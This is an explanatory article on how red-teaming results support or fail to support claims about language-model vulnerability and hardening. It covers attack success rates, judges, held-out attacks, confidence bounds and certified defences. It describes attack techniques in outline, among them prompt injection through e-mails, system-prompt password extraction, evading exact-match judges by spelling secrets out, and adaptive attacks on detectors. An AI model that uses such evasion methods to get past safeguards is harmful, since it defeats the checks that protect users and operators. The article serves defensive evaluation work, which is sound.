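# Predicting a model's vulnerability before deployment, and the evidence needed for a hardening claim

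## What a vulnerability prediction and a hardening claim assert

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, attack their own models before releasing them, a practice called red teaming. Testers try to get a model to do something it should refuse and count how often they succeed, and the developer often publishes the count. Developers use these results to make two kinds of statement. A vulnerability prediction estimates how a model will fare under attack once people are using it. A hardening claim, made about an update or a new safeguard, is a claim that attacks now succeed less often or require more resources than before. Both go beyond the test results, because the attacks that matter are the ones people will try after release, which the developer does not have yet.

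### What the developer measured and what the reader infers

A typical hardening claim is that an update cuts successful attacks from 20% to 4%. Suppose the developer wrote 500 attacks and ran each once against the old version, where 100 succeeded, and once against the new one, where 20 did. The percentages describe only those runs, but most readers will also infer that the update will stop about four in five of the attacks other people come up with, and perhaps that the model is now safe enough to use.

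Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call these a descriptive, an inferential and an evaluative claim, and explain the difference with a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one, the descriptive claim that survival in the trial was higher on the new drug is indisputable. The inferential claim that the new drug will do better for other patients depends on how closely those in the trial resemble them. The evaluative claim that it is the better drug also depends on side effects and price, which a survival rate doesn't measure. If anything, the analogy understates the developer's difficulty, because attackers, unlike diseases, can read about a model's defenses and change their approach.

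Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several such figures for Claude working in a web browser, where a page or an e-mail may contain hidden instructions for the model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that new mitigations had reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the test had 123 cases and called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He accepted the measurement but rejected the evaluation of it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards, and added that even 1% is a meaningful risk.

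In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that the company had retired its first test, on which attacks no longer succeeded against its newest models, and moved to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. On the new test, 16.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. Other conditions also differed, including the model's reasoning setting, so the gap between 1.4% on the first test and 16.7% on the new one does not measure only the strength of the new attacks. Both figures could be correct, but a customer could not have worked out the second from the first. With all safeguards on, at most 0.3% of attacks on the new test succeed against Anthropic's recent models, though this figure too applies only to that test's attacks.

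### The basic terms, with a password as the example

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that an application's developer places before the conversation. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the code. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not take part, for instance because they handled only audio.

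In a **jailbreak**, a user gets a model to produce something it is meant to refuse. In a **prompt injection**, an attacker puts an instruction in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an e-mail that contains a line telling the model to send the password to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by who is working against whom. Serpa and colleagues instead count jailbreaks as the kind of prompt injection that aims at harmful content, so they describe their own game as prompt injection. Dividing attacks by attacker is more useful for prediction, because a jailbreaker types into the chat window while an injector has to get text in front of someone else's model. The technical weakness is much the same in both cases. As the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt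 injection is not SQL injection*, the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

The **threat model** describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and how much effort they can put in. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the password game, the attacker is a user who can send any message, switch languages and react to refusals, but cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: full access, including the weights; access to the model's answers and the probabilities behind them; and access to the answers alone. A success rate measured at one level is a poor predictor of the rate at another.

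The **attack success rate** (ASR) is the share of trials that count as successes, and it depends heavily on the **attempt budget**, the number of tries an attacker gets at one goal before the trial counts as failed. An open competition at a 2024 machine-learning conference had teams on both sides of the password game. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* that attackers got the password in 5,461 of 137,063 chats, an ASR of 4% per chat, and broke each of the 44 defences at least once, an ASR of 100% per defence.

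The **judge** is the person, text search or language model that decides whether an attack succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) separates a judge's errors from choices about attempts, because results from one attempt and from a hundred would not be comparable even with a perfectly accurate judge. When the target is a password, the judge can be a text search for the exact string. This search never mistakes a refusal for a leak, but it can miss a leak. One team in the competition had the model spell out the password in repeated words, with four apples standing for a lower-case "a", and an exact search would have scored that as a failed attack.

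A **static test** is a fixed list of attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. An **adaptive attacker** knows the defence or probes it, and changes the attack in response. Several teams in the competition planted decoy passwords. A static test would have collected only the decoys. One winning team noticed the same strings kept coming back, concluded they were fakes, and told the model to ignore them until the real password appeared. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers to break 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

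A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. One leaked password proves that a model can leak it. Fifty models did not leak their passwords under attacks that worked on 296 others, which is some evidence that they are resistant, but Serpa and colleagues treat it only as evidence that their own attempts failed.

### Three kinds of prediction

Someone who asks how vulnerable a model is may want any of three predictions, and a method that works well for one may be useless for the others.

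A company choosing a model wants to know *which of several models is weaker*. A metric can answer this if it ranks the models correctly under unseen attacks, even if the rates it predicts are far off. A hardening claim includes at least a ranking of two models, the version before the update and the version after.

Someone building a filter for a single model wants to know which inputs will succeed against that model. The answer depends on the model as well as the input, so any list of successful jailbreaks is specific to a target. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) sent the same 100 disguised harmful requests to three models. An automated judge rated 27 as successful against Llama, 70 against Mistral and 10 against Qwen.

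A developer about to release a model to millions of people needs to know *how often, or how badly, it will fail at that scale*. This requires facts that no attack test contains, including the base rate, which is the share of attacks in the traffic. Suppose the model has ten million conversations in a month and each attack has a 4% chance of success. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, 40 passwords leak; if one in 100 is, 4,000 do. A model's answers also vary from one try to the next, so each message has its own elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a message with a tiny probability will eventually succeed if enough people send it. Where all users share a single password, the first leak does the damage, so an average over attacks is the wrong thing to forecast.

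### Degrees of "held out"

A fair test of any of these predictions uses held-out attacks, meaning attacks that played no part in building the defence or fitting the metric. Some kinds of held-out attack are much more novel than others, and they are listed here from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What is new in the test | With the password |
|---|---|
| New prompts of a known attack | The defenders know "translate the code into French"; the test rewords it |
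| A new method in a known family | The test asks for a French voice-over script containing the code |
| A new family | The defenders know only language tricks; the test poses as a security audit |
| An attacker unknown to the defenders | An outside team picks its own methods |
| An attacker responding to the defence | The team discovers the decoys and works around them |
| Attacks invented after release | A trick that nobody had thought of at the time of the test |

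The order describes what is allowed to differ and does not guarantee difficulty, since an outside team may use an old attack. But even the first few rows differ considerably. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses two designs. One includes every type of attack in both the training and the test data, and the other leaves a whole family out of training. The paper treats the first as a measure of fit to the collection rather than of generalization. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which studies network intrusion detectors rather than language models, suggests how much this choice can matter. Its two detectors each caught nearly all attacks of known types, but when the researchers left a type out of training, one detector caught 76% of it on average and the other 40%.

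Splitting the data by date usually doesn't test how well detectors handle future attacks. The same study trained detectors on the earliest 70% of each attack family and tested them on the latest 30%, so the test traffic was newer but came from families already in the training data. Detection of these known attacks hardly fell.

Even "a new family" is imprecise, because there is no agreed definition of how broad a family is. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training. All four of those families were ways of extracting a system prompt, and they may have been closely related. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports that predictors of success often did worse than guessing when the held-out attacks were different jailbreaking methods. *Escalate or Close* (2026)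 adds that when a language model is used as a detector, the "new" family may have been in its original training data, which providers do not fully document.

The same scale applies to developers' own figures. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports an attack success rate below 0.08% in internal testing "that combines known effective attack techniques", so the tests may include new combinations but only known techniques. No test before release can reach the last row of the table. The nearest substitute is to record the prediction, leave it unchanged, and wait to see whether it holds.

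### Correlation, AUROC and three kinds of validity

The usual measure of how well a metric compares models is **correlation**, a number from −1 to 1. It is near 1 if models that score higher on the metric also tend to be easier to attack, near 0 if the two have no consistent relation, and negative if higher-scoring models tend to be harder to attack. A high correlation does not mean the predicted success rates are accurate. If a metric predicts attack success rates of 1%, 2% and 3% for three models and the real rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is still 1.

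Researchers mostly use **AUROC** to measure how well a metric picks out the inputs that will succeed as attacks. AUROC is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5, and a lower value means the metric tends to rank failed attacks above successful ones. Luo and colleagues sent 100 disguised requests to Llama, of which 27 succeeded and 73 failed, giving 1,971 pairs of one success and one failure. The score being tested had an AUROC of 0.220, so it ordered only about 434 of those pairs correctly.

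The researchers trained the score to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the model's internal activity before any answer appeared. It did this reasonably well, reaching 0.936 on plain requests and 0.803 on disguised ones, but it could not predict which harmful requests would work. A password filter might fail in the same way if it were excellent at spotting requests for the password, but the messages that actually obtained it looked least like such requests. There were only 27 successes, but the whole 95% interval, from 0.109 to 0.343, is well below chance.

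Luo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity for a metric, each of which needs its own evidence. *Construct validity* means that the metric measures the property its makers trained it on, here harmful intent. *Outcome validity* means that it ranks real successes above real failures for a named target and judge. *Decision validity* means that a fixed threshold, the score above which a filter blocks a message, keeps working as intended.

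A threshold can fail even when the ranking is good. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack, with harmless prompts for comparison. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts it caught only 11% of the attacks. A lower threshold caught all of them, while the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Nearly nine-tenths of the attacks had scored just below the original threshold but above about 92% of harmless prompts. That ranking gives the detector a high AUROC, but an operator who can block only one harmless message in twenty would miss most of these attacks.

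The share of messages flagged also depended on where the messages came from. Tehabsim and colleagues set the cut-off to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions. At that cut-off, the detector flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' harmless messages, depending on the model it was guarding. The attacks in these experiments were published prompts, and none of the attackers was trying to get past the detector.

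## What statistics can and cannot show about attacks that were not tested

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 attacks and none succeeds. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate may well be higher. A model that fails on average once in 2,000 attempts would pass the same test about 61% of the time. Testers can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be, but the main problem is that the calculation holds only if later attacks resemble the ones in the test.

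### The rule of three

If every attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. With n = 1,000 the upper bound is 0.3%, and at that rate a million attempts would produce about 3,000 successes. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need about three million attacks without a success.

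The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests. If the true rate were above 0.3%, 1,000 attempts would all fail less than one time in twenty. A small apparent improvement can also be due to chance. Suppose a developer counts three successes in 1,000 attempts before an update and none in 1,000 after it. If the true rate was 0.3% both times, the second result would still occur about one time in twenty.

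Papers differ slightly in the constant. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between rates too high and rates too low. Its formula, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), gives about 3.7/n at 95% confidence, or 0.37% for 1,000 attempts.

Either way, the trials have to be independent draws from the same distribution as the future attacks. The attacks in a test set are often not independent. A set of 1,000 may combine each of 20 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests. If a template that fails on one request fails on nearly all of them, the test is closer to 20 independent trials than 1,000, and with n = 20 the exact bound is 14%.

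The same-distribution condition is harder to meet, and more testing doesn't help. If one future attack in ten uses a method that is absent from the test and always works, the real success rate is at least 10%, no matter how many old attacks the developer ran without a success.

### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

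1 − (1 − p)^k

Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The 392 comes from an earlier jailbreaking study that sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings and counted a request as broken if the best-scoring answer was a success. By the same formula, a model that gets through 1,000 attempts without failing could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, the rule-of-three limit, and at that rate it would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000.

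Independence here means that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This assumption is reasonable when the same message is sent repeatedly in fresh conversations, since the model's output is partly random. It is wrong for an attacker whose chances improve by learning from each refusal, and for one whose account the provider suspends after the fifth try.

The formula can also mislead when p is an average over different requests. Two models can both have an average success rate of 1%, even though every harmful request works 1% of the time on the first, while on the second one request in 100 always works and the others never do. After 392 attempts at each request, attackers will have got answers to about 98% of requests on the first model and 1% on the second. If a developer reports only the average, readers can't tell these models apart. For a given average,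 the share of requests answered is highest when every request is equally likely to work, so putting an average into the formula tends to overstate that share.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on 100 harmful requests. The average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% across most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At higher temperatures, many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a request with a small chance on each try can succeed at least once in 49 tries.

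In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

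An automated judge made these decisions, and repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would produce at least one false success for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge was much more accurate, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Two base-rate problems

A test tells a developer how often a detector raises an alarm when the message is an attack. Someone reading the alarms has the reverse question, which is how often an alarm means an attack. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it needs the base rate:

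P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

In this hypothetical example, one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless conversations. A million conversations then divide as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, only 95 (0.94%) are real, even though the detector is right at least 95% of the time on both attacks and harmless messages. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. In practice the rate may be well above 1%. The detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested flagged at least 12% of real users' harmless messages, and at that rate fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

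False alarms matter for a claim that a detector has made a model safer. If the operator blocks every flagged message, the detector stops 95 attacks but also blocks 9,999 harmless messages. If an employee reviews the flagged conversations instead, they will read more than 100 harmless ones for every attack and may stop reading carefully.

The second problem is that when few defences are sound, most of those that pass a fairly accurate test can still be breakable. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed defences, 950 are breakable, meaning that a skilled attacker with a stated budget would get through. A vulnerability metric that flags 90% of breakable defences and passes 80% of sound ones would pass 95 breakable defences and 40 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 defences that pass, about 30%, would be sound.

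The metric is useful because a defence that passes is six times as likely to be sound as one picked at random. But if a developer announces that a defence has passed a 90%-accurate test, most readers will wrongly conclude that it has a 90% chance of being sound. For that to be true under these assumptions, the metric would have to flag about 99.5% of breakable defences.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that 95% of defences are breakable. If only half were, a defence that passed the same metric would have an 89% chance of being sound. Nasr and colleagues broke the 12 published defences they attacked, so a high figure isn't absurd, but those 12 were not a random sample. The 90% and the 80% are also uncertain, because they would come from existing defences and attacks.

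### Bounds from below and bounds from above

The quantity discussed so far is an average, but the risk from a determined attacker depends on the worst case, which is the highest elicitation probability among all the inputs the attacker could send. An attack search can establish a lower bound on the worst case, and raise it, but can't establish an upper bound. If testers find a jailbreak that works 40% of the time, the worst case is at least 40%. If they search for another month and find nothing better, they still can't rule out a worst case of 100%.

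The 0.3% from the rule of three is an upper bound only on the average over the test's distribution. An upper bound on the worst case requires an argument that covers every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers call such an argument a **certificate**, and the property it proves **certified robustness**.

The model case is randomised smoothing, which comes from image recognition. As Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, recount, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to build a classifier whose answer provably stays the same under small changes to the image. For a photo of a cat, it works like this:

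1. Make many copies of the photo and add random noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on every copy and return the label that gets the most votes.
3. From the votes, work out a figure p such that, with high confidence, at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the label "cat".
4. If p is above one half, no altered photo within the distance R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the winning label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

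The proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of the original photo and noisy copies of the attacker's version. When the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the two sets of copies look much alike, so the votes on them can't differ much. This holds for any classifier and any change that small, however cleverly the attacker chose it.

The guarantee covers a small region. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, its radius R is about 1.16, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value in a 224 by 224 colour photo equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.003 per value, which is less than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The certificate doesn't apply to an attacker who puts a large sticker over the cat, because that change is far outside the region.

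### What certificates for language models cover

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in a pixel's brightness. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and an attacker can replace the whole prompt. Researchers have therefore had to add assumptions or narrow what they certify.

SmoothLLM, an early defence of this type, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers amount to a jailbreak. The idea is that automatically generated attacks, which often end in gibberish, stop working after a few typos. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the formal certificate, which assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that changing k or more of its characters always makes the attack fail.

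Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that an attack always fails once enough of its characters are changed, using two models with seven billion parameters each. Attack success fell as they changed more characters, but not to zero. One of their fitted curves gives a success rate of about 10% after ten changes and levels off at 4.3%. They therefore replace "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε", and estimate ε from the measured attacks. This claim is more accurate, but the certificate now depends on data from two known attack methods, used by an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. If a new attack tolerates character changes better, the certificate no longer holds.

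Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair the scrambled copies, for instance by paraphrasing them, before the model sees them. Their theorem guarantees that the vote refuses a harmful prompt with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy gets a refusal with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

where N is the number of copies. For a 95% guarantee with ten copies, α has to be at least 89%; with 100 copies, 62% is enough. The mathematics is sound, but α belongs to a particular attack prompt, and for an attack that nobody has seen its value is unknown. Below one half, voting makes things worse. If a single copy gets a refusal 40% of the time, a vote among eleven gets one only 25% of the time.

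Cheng and colleagues come closer to the original method. They hide a random selection of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in each copy, and calculate how many tokens an attacker may replace before the majority could change. This number is the certified radius. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot change the surrounding template, and it does not cover a completely rewritten prompt. With their recommended setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens in each copy, they report a median certified radius of eight tokens.

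The paper's own proof doesn't support that figure. If ρ is the chance that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens, the theorem requires a gap between the two vote shares of more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2(1 − ρ), which is larger by 1. When each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, even a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies and could in principle change 70% of the votes. In that case ρ is 0.3 and the gap would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because two vote shares can never differ by more than 1.

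Another line of work bounds the probability of a bad answer to one fixed prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree of possible answers, most likely branches first, and uses a fixed checker to sort them into acceptable and unacceptable. Answers it hasn't explored could be either. If the acceptable answers found so far account for 80% of the probability and the unacceptable ones for 5%, the true chance of an unacceptable answer is between 5% and 20%. Unlike an estimate from sampling, this range is certain, given the checker.

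In one experiment they gave the model Qwen3-4B 300 prompts that tempted it to write insecure code. They certified 103 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, and couldn't decide the other 143. A prompt counted as safe if it led to a bad answer at most 10% of the time. At that limit, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The experiments capped answers at 16 or 32 tokens, a sentence or two, because the tree grows too fast beyond that. The guarantees also apply to only one temperature, and temperature can matter a good deal. Nazeri and colleagues, who prove lower bounds for single prompts in a similar way, sampled answers to one prompt and found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

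To draw conclusions about more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a large bank of requests combined with jailbreak instructions. For a task about leaking e-mail addresses, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the bank is risky for each of five models. This strong result is a lower bound on the failure rate.

Lower bounds on a model's safety tend to be loose. *Lumos* (2025) combined each of ten prompts with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks and certified a range for the chance of a safe answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, that range averaged 39% to 90% across the prompts.

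In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) get a bound that holds against adversarial inputs by certifying only how likely a system is to produce text outside its intended domain. A company could use this to show that its customer-support bot will almost never write about explosives, whatever a user types. The company would not learn whether a user can talk the bot into an improper refund, because refunds are within the bot's domain.

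### An opponent who chooses the input

Results from a sample of attacks can predict how untested attacks will do when attacks are chosen without regard to whether they will succeed. Attackers instead look for the worst case, and a low average success rate in the sample doesn't limit what they can find.

If exactly one prompt in a set of 10,000 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 0.01%. A tester who tries 1,000 of them at random has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but an attacker who knows the working prompt succeeds every time. An upper bound on the average does limit how common such prompts can be, since an average of at most 0.3% means that at most 0.3% of prompts work every time. In a set of a million equally likely prompts, that still allows 3,000. An attacker needs only one, and it can come from outside the set.

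Even a simple search can move from the average towards the maximum. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the rewrites adversarial, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million. One of the 25 rewrites, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", raised it to 28%. At these rates, ten tries at the rewrite have a 96% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, while 10,000 tries at the original have a chance of about one in 800. Methods that extrapolate the tail of such scores can estimate the worst of many future queries, but only if those queries come from the same source as the tested ones.

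A similar problem arises when a developer chooses which safeguard to release based on test results. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a safeguard, all with a true failure rate of 0.3%, tests each on 1,000 attacks, and releases one that blocks them all. Each version has a 5% chance of blocking all 1,000, so if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The developer then reports zero successes in 1,000 and an upper bound of 0.3%, as if there had been only one version. But the chance that this procedure gives a wrong bound is far above 5%.

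The remedy is to divide the permitted error among the versions, as *C-SafeGen* (2026) does when it certifies several configurations of a safety system at once. With 20 versions, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, and the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 attacks with no failures doubles to about 0.6%. This correction works when the developer only selects among finished versions. If the developer trains the model on the test attacks themselves, no correction works, because the model may have learned to refuse those 1,000 wordings and little else. The measured failure rate is then zero, but it can't be used to estimate how often other attacks would succeed.

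Attackers can also break that connection once they know the metric or can query the detector built on it. If an attacker writes 100 versions of the same message, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector that catches 95% of attacks, the chance that at least one gets past is 99.4%. Versions of one message share most of their weaknesses, so the real figure for random rewording is probably lower. But an attacker who can see the detector's scores can keep whichever changes lower the score instead of rewording at random.

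## When attack success rates measure the same thing and can be compared

A hardening claim compares attack success rates from before and after an update. The comparison can mislead even when each test includes thousands of attacks and chance has almost no effect, because the two rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Most of their examples come from research that ranks jailbreaking methods, but the conditions apply equally to comparisons between two versions of a model.

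### Two conditions for a comparison

Comparing two attack success rates requires *conceptual coherence*, meaning that they estimate quantities worth comparing. In a drug trial, it would be incoherent to compare two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The comparison also requires *measurement validity*, meaning that each rate is a good estimate of its own quantity. Larger samples and narrower confidence intervals don't help meet either condition.

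To say what an attack success rate estimates, a tester has to extend the usual threat model with a definition of success and the frequency of each harmful goal among attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues call this extended version a probabilistic threat model. In the test, a judge stands in for the definition of success and a list of requests stands in for the attackers' goals. The tester also has to decide how to combine individual attempts into one percentage, and this decision alone can change the percentage several-fold.

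### Attempts, sampling settings and definitions of success

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that varies the model's sampling settings. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, against 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. But Generation Exploitation had the 392 tries per request described earlier, while GCG had one. GCG ran 500 search steps for each string, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the strings it produced along the way.

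The sampling settings also contributed less than the 89% suggests. The 49-try experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues repeated this one and found that higher temperatures mostly raised the success rate over many tries, not the rate for a single try. Two tests at different temperatures can therefore have similar single-try rates but very different rates over many tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024). Each jailbreak got about 50 tries per request, but the baseline, the same request without a jailbreak, got one. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline rate was 31%, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries too, at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and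 the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage probably came from the extra tries.

A developer could make the same mistake when testing an update. If a request works 5% of the time, it has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. A developer who gives attackers 50 tries against the old version and one against the new would report a drop from 92% to 5%, even if the model had not changed.

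Papers also use the same name for different calculations. Suppose a tester has three jailbreak templates, and each works on a different third of the requests. The attack success rate is 100% if a request counts as broken when any template works, but 33% if the tester reports only the best template's rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the first calculation and others use it for the second. Some papers also score their attacks on the same requests they tuned them on, while others score them on new requests. Readers often can't tell which method a paper used, and they can't recalculate the rate unless the researchers kept the result of every attempt.

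### Requests that are not harmful

The list of requests can undermine a comparison even when everything else matches. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. One of them was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Without any jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with up to 94% in some categories. A high rate on this list may only mean that the models answered harmless questions.

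Chu and colleagues presented an attack success rate above 80% in the political activities category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten requests against OpenAI's policy at the time and judged that complying would clearly violate it in one case and clearly not in two, with the other seven borderline. Several of the requests are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as help build a lobbying system, and a model can answer yes without doing it. With requests like these, a developer could lower the attack success rate by making the model refuse more harmless questions.

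Comparisons between categories are also a problem because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. If a model complies more often with requests about adult content than about crime, the crime requests may have been more blatant. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if the requests in both categories come from real traffic, since the rates then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

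### What happens when only the judge changes

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the judge in *When Scanners Lie* by having two judges label the same answers. They collected the answers with Garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model many types of attack and reports a success rate for each. They ran 25 types against three models, with up to 100 prompts per type and three repetitions, which produced about 23,000 answers. One judge was Garak's default for each attack, usually a simple text rule, and the other was the language model Grok 4.1. A text rule might look for standard refusal phrases, so it would count a refusal worded differently as a successful attack.

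The judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers for 22 of the 25 attack types, and on more than half for six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% for one type to 97% for another. These figures count differences in individual verdicts. The success rates can differ by less, because answers that only the first judge marks as successes offset answers that only the second does.

Their proposed correction has two phases:

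1. Run two judges on the same answers and flag every attack type on which they disagree more than 5% of the time.
2. For the flagged types, have a third model label the answers without seeing the earlier verdicts, and keep whichever judge agrees with it more often.

Garak's default judges agreed with GPT-5.2, the third model, on 72% of answers in the flagged types, and Grok agreed with it on 89%. The first author labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which is reassuring but is one person's opinion. The default judges agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did on four of the 22 types, so replacing only some of the default judges with Grok gave slightly higher agreement than replacing them all.

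Erez and colleagues also state that reported scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They calculated this range as the success rate plus or minus the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. This is the largest difference the disagreements could cause, not one they observed, and the real difference is smaller whenever some disagreements cancel out.

A much larger rescoring measured how much the rate changed between judges. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked the small model Qwen2.5-3B by adding random noise to its numerical representation of 400 harmful requests. He made 100 noisy versions of each request and sampled 300 answers to each version, for 12 million answers in total. The Granite Guardian judge marked 4.4% of these answers as unsafe, while the HarmBench judge marked 0.3%. Only 0.12% were marked unsafe by both.

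HarmBench, the stricter judge, probably gives a rate several times too low, while Granite's 4.4% may be close to the truth because its many false alarms happen to offset its many misses. In a human check of 500 answers from a related run of four million, 79% of the answers HarmBench had flagged were harmful, against 14% for Granite. But 3 of the 96 usable answers that both judges had passed were harmful too. Both judges passed about 3.8 million answers, so this small sample implies that they both missed roughly 120,000 harmful ones, about four times as many as the two judges together correctly flagged. The true rate would then be around 3.7%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 9%.

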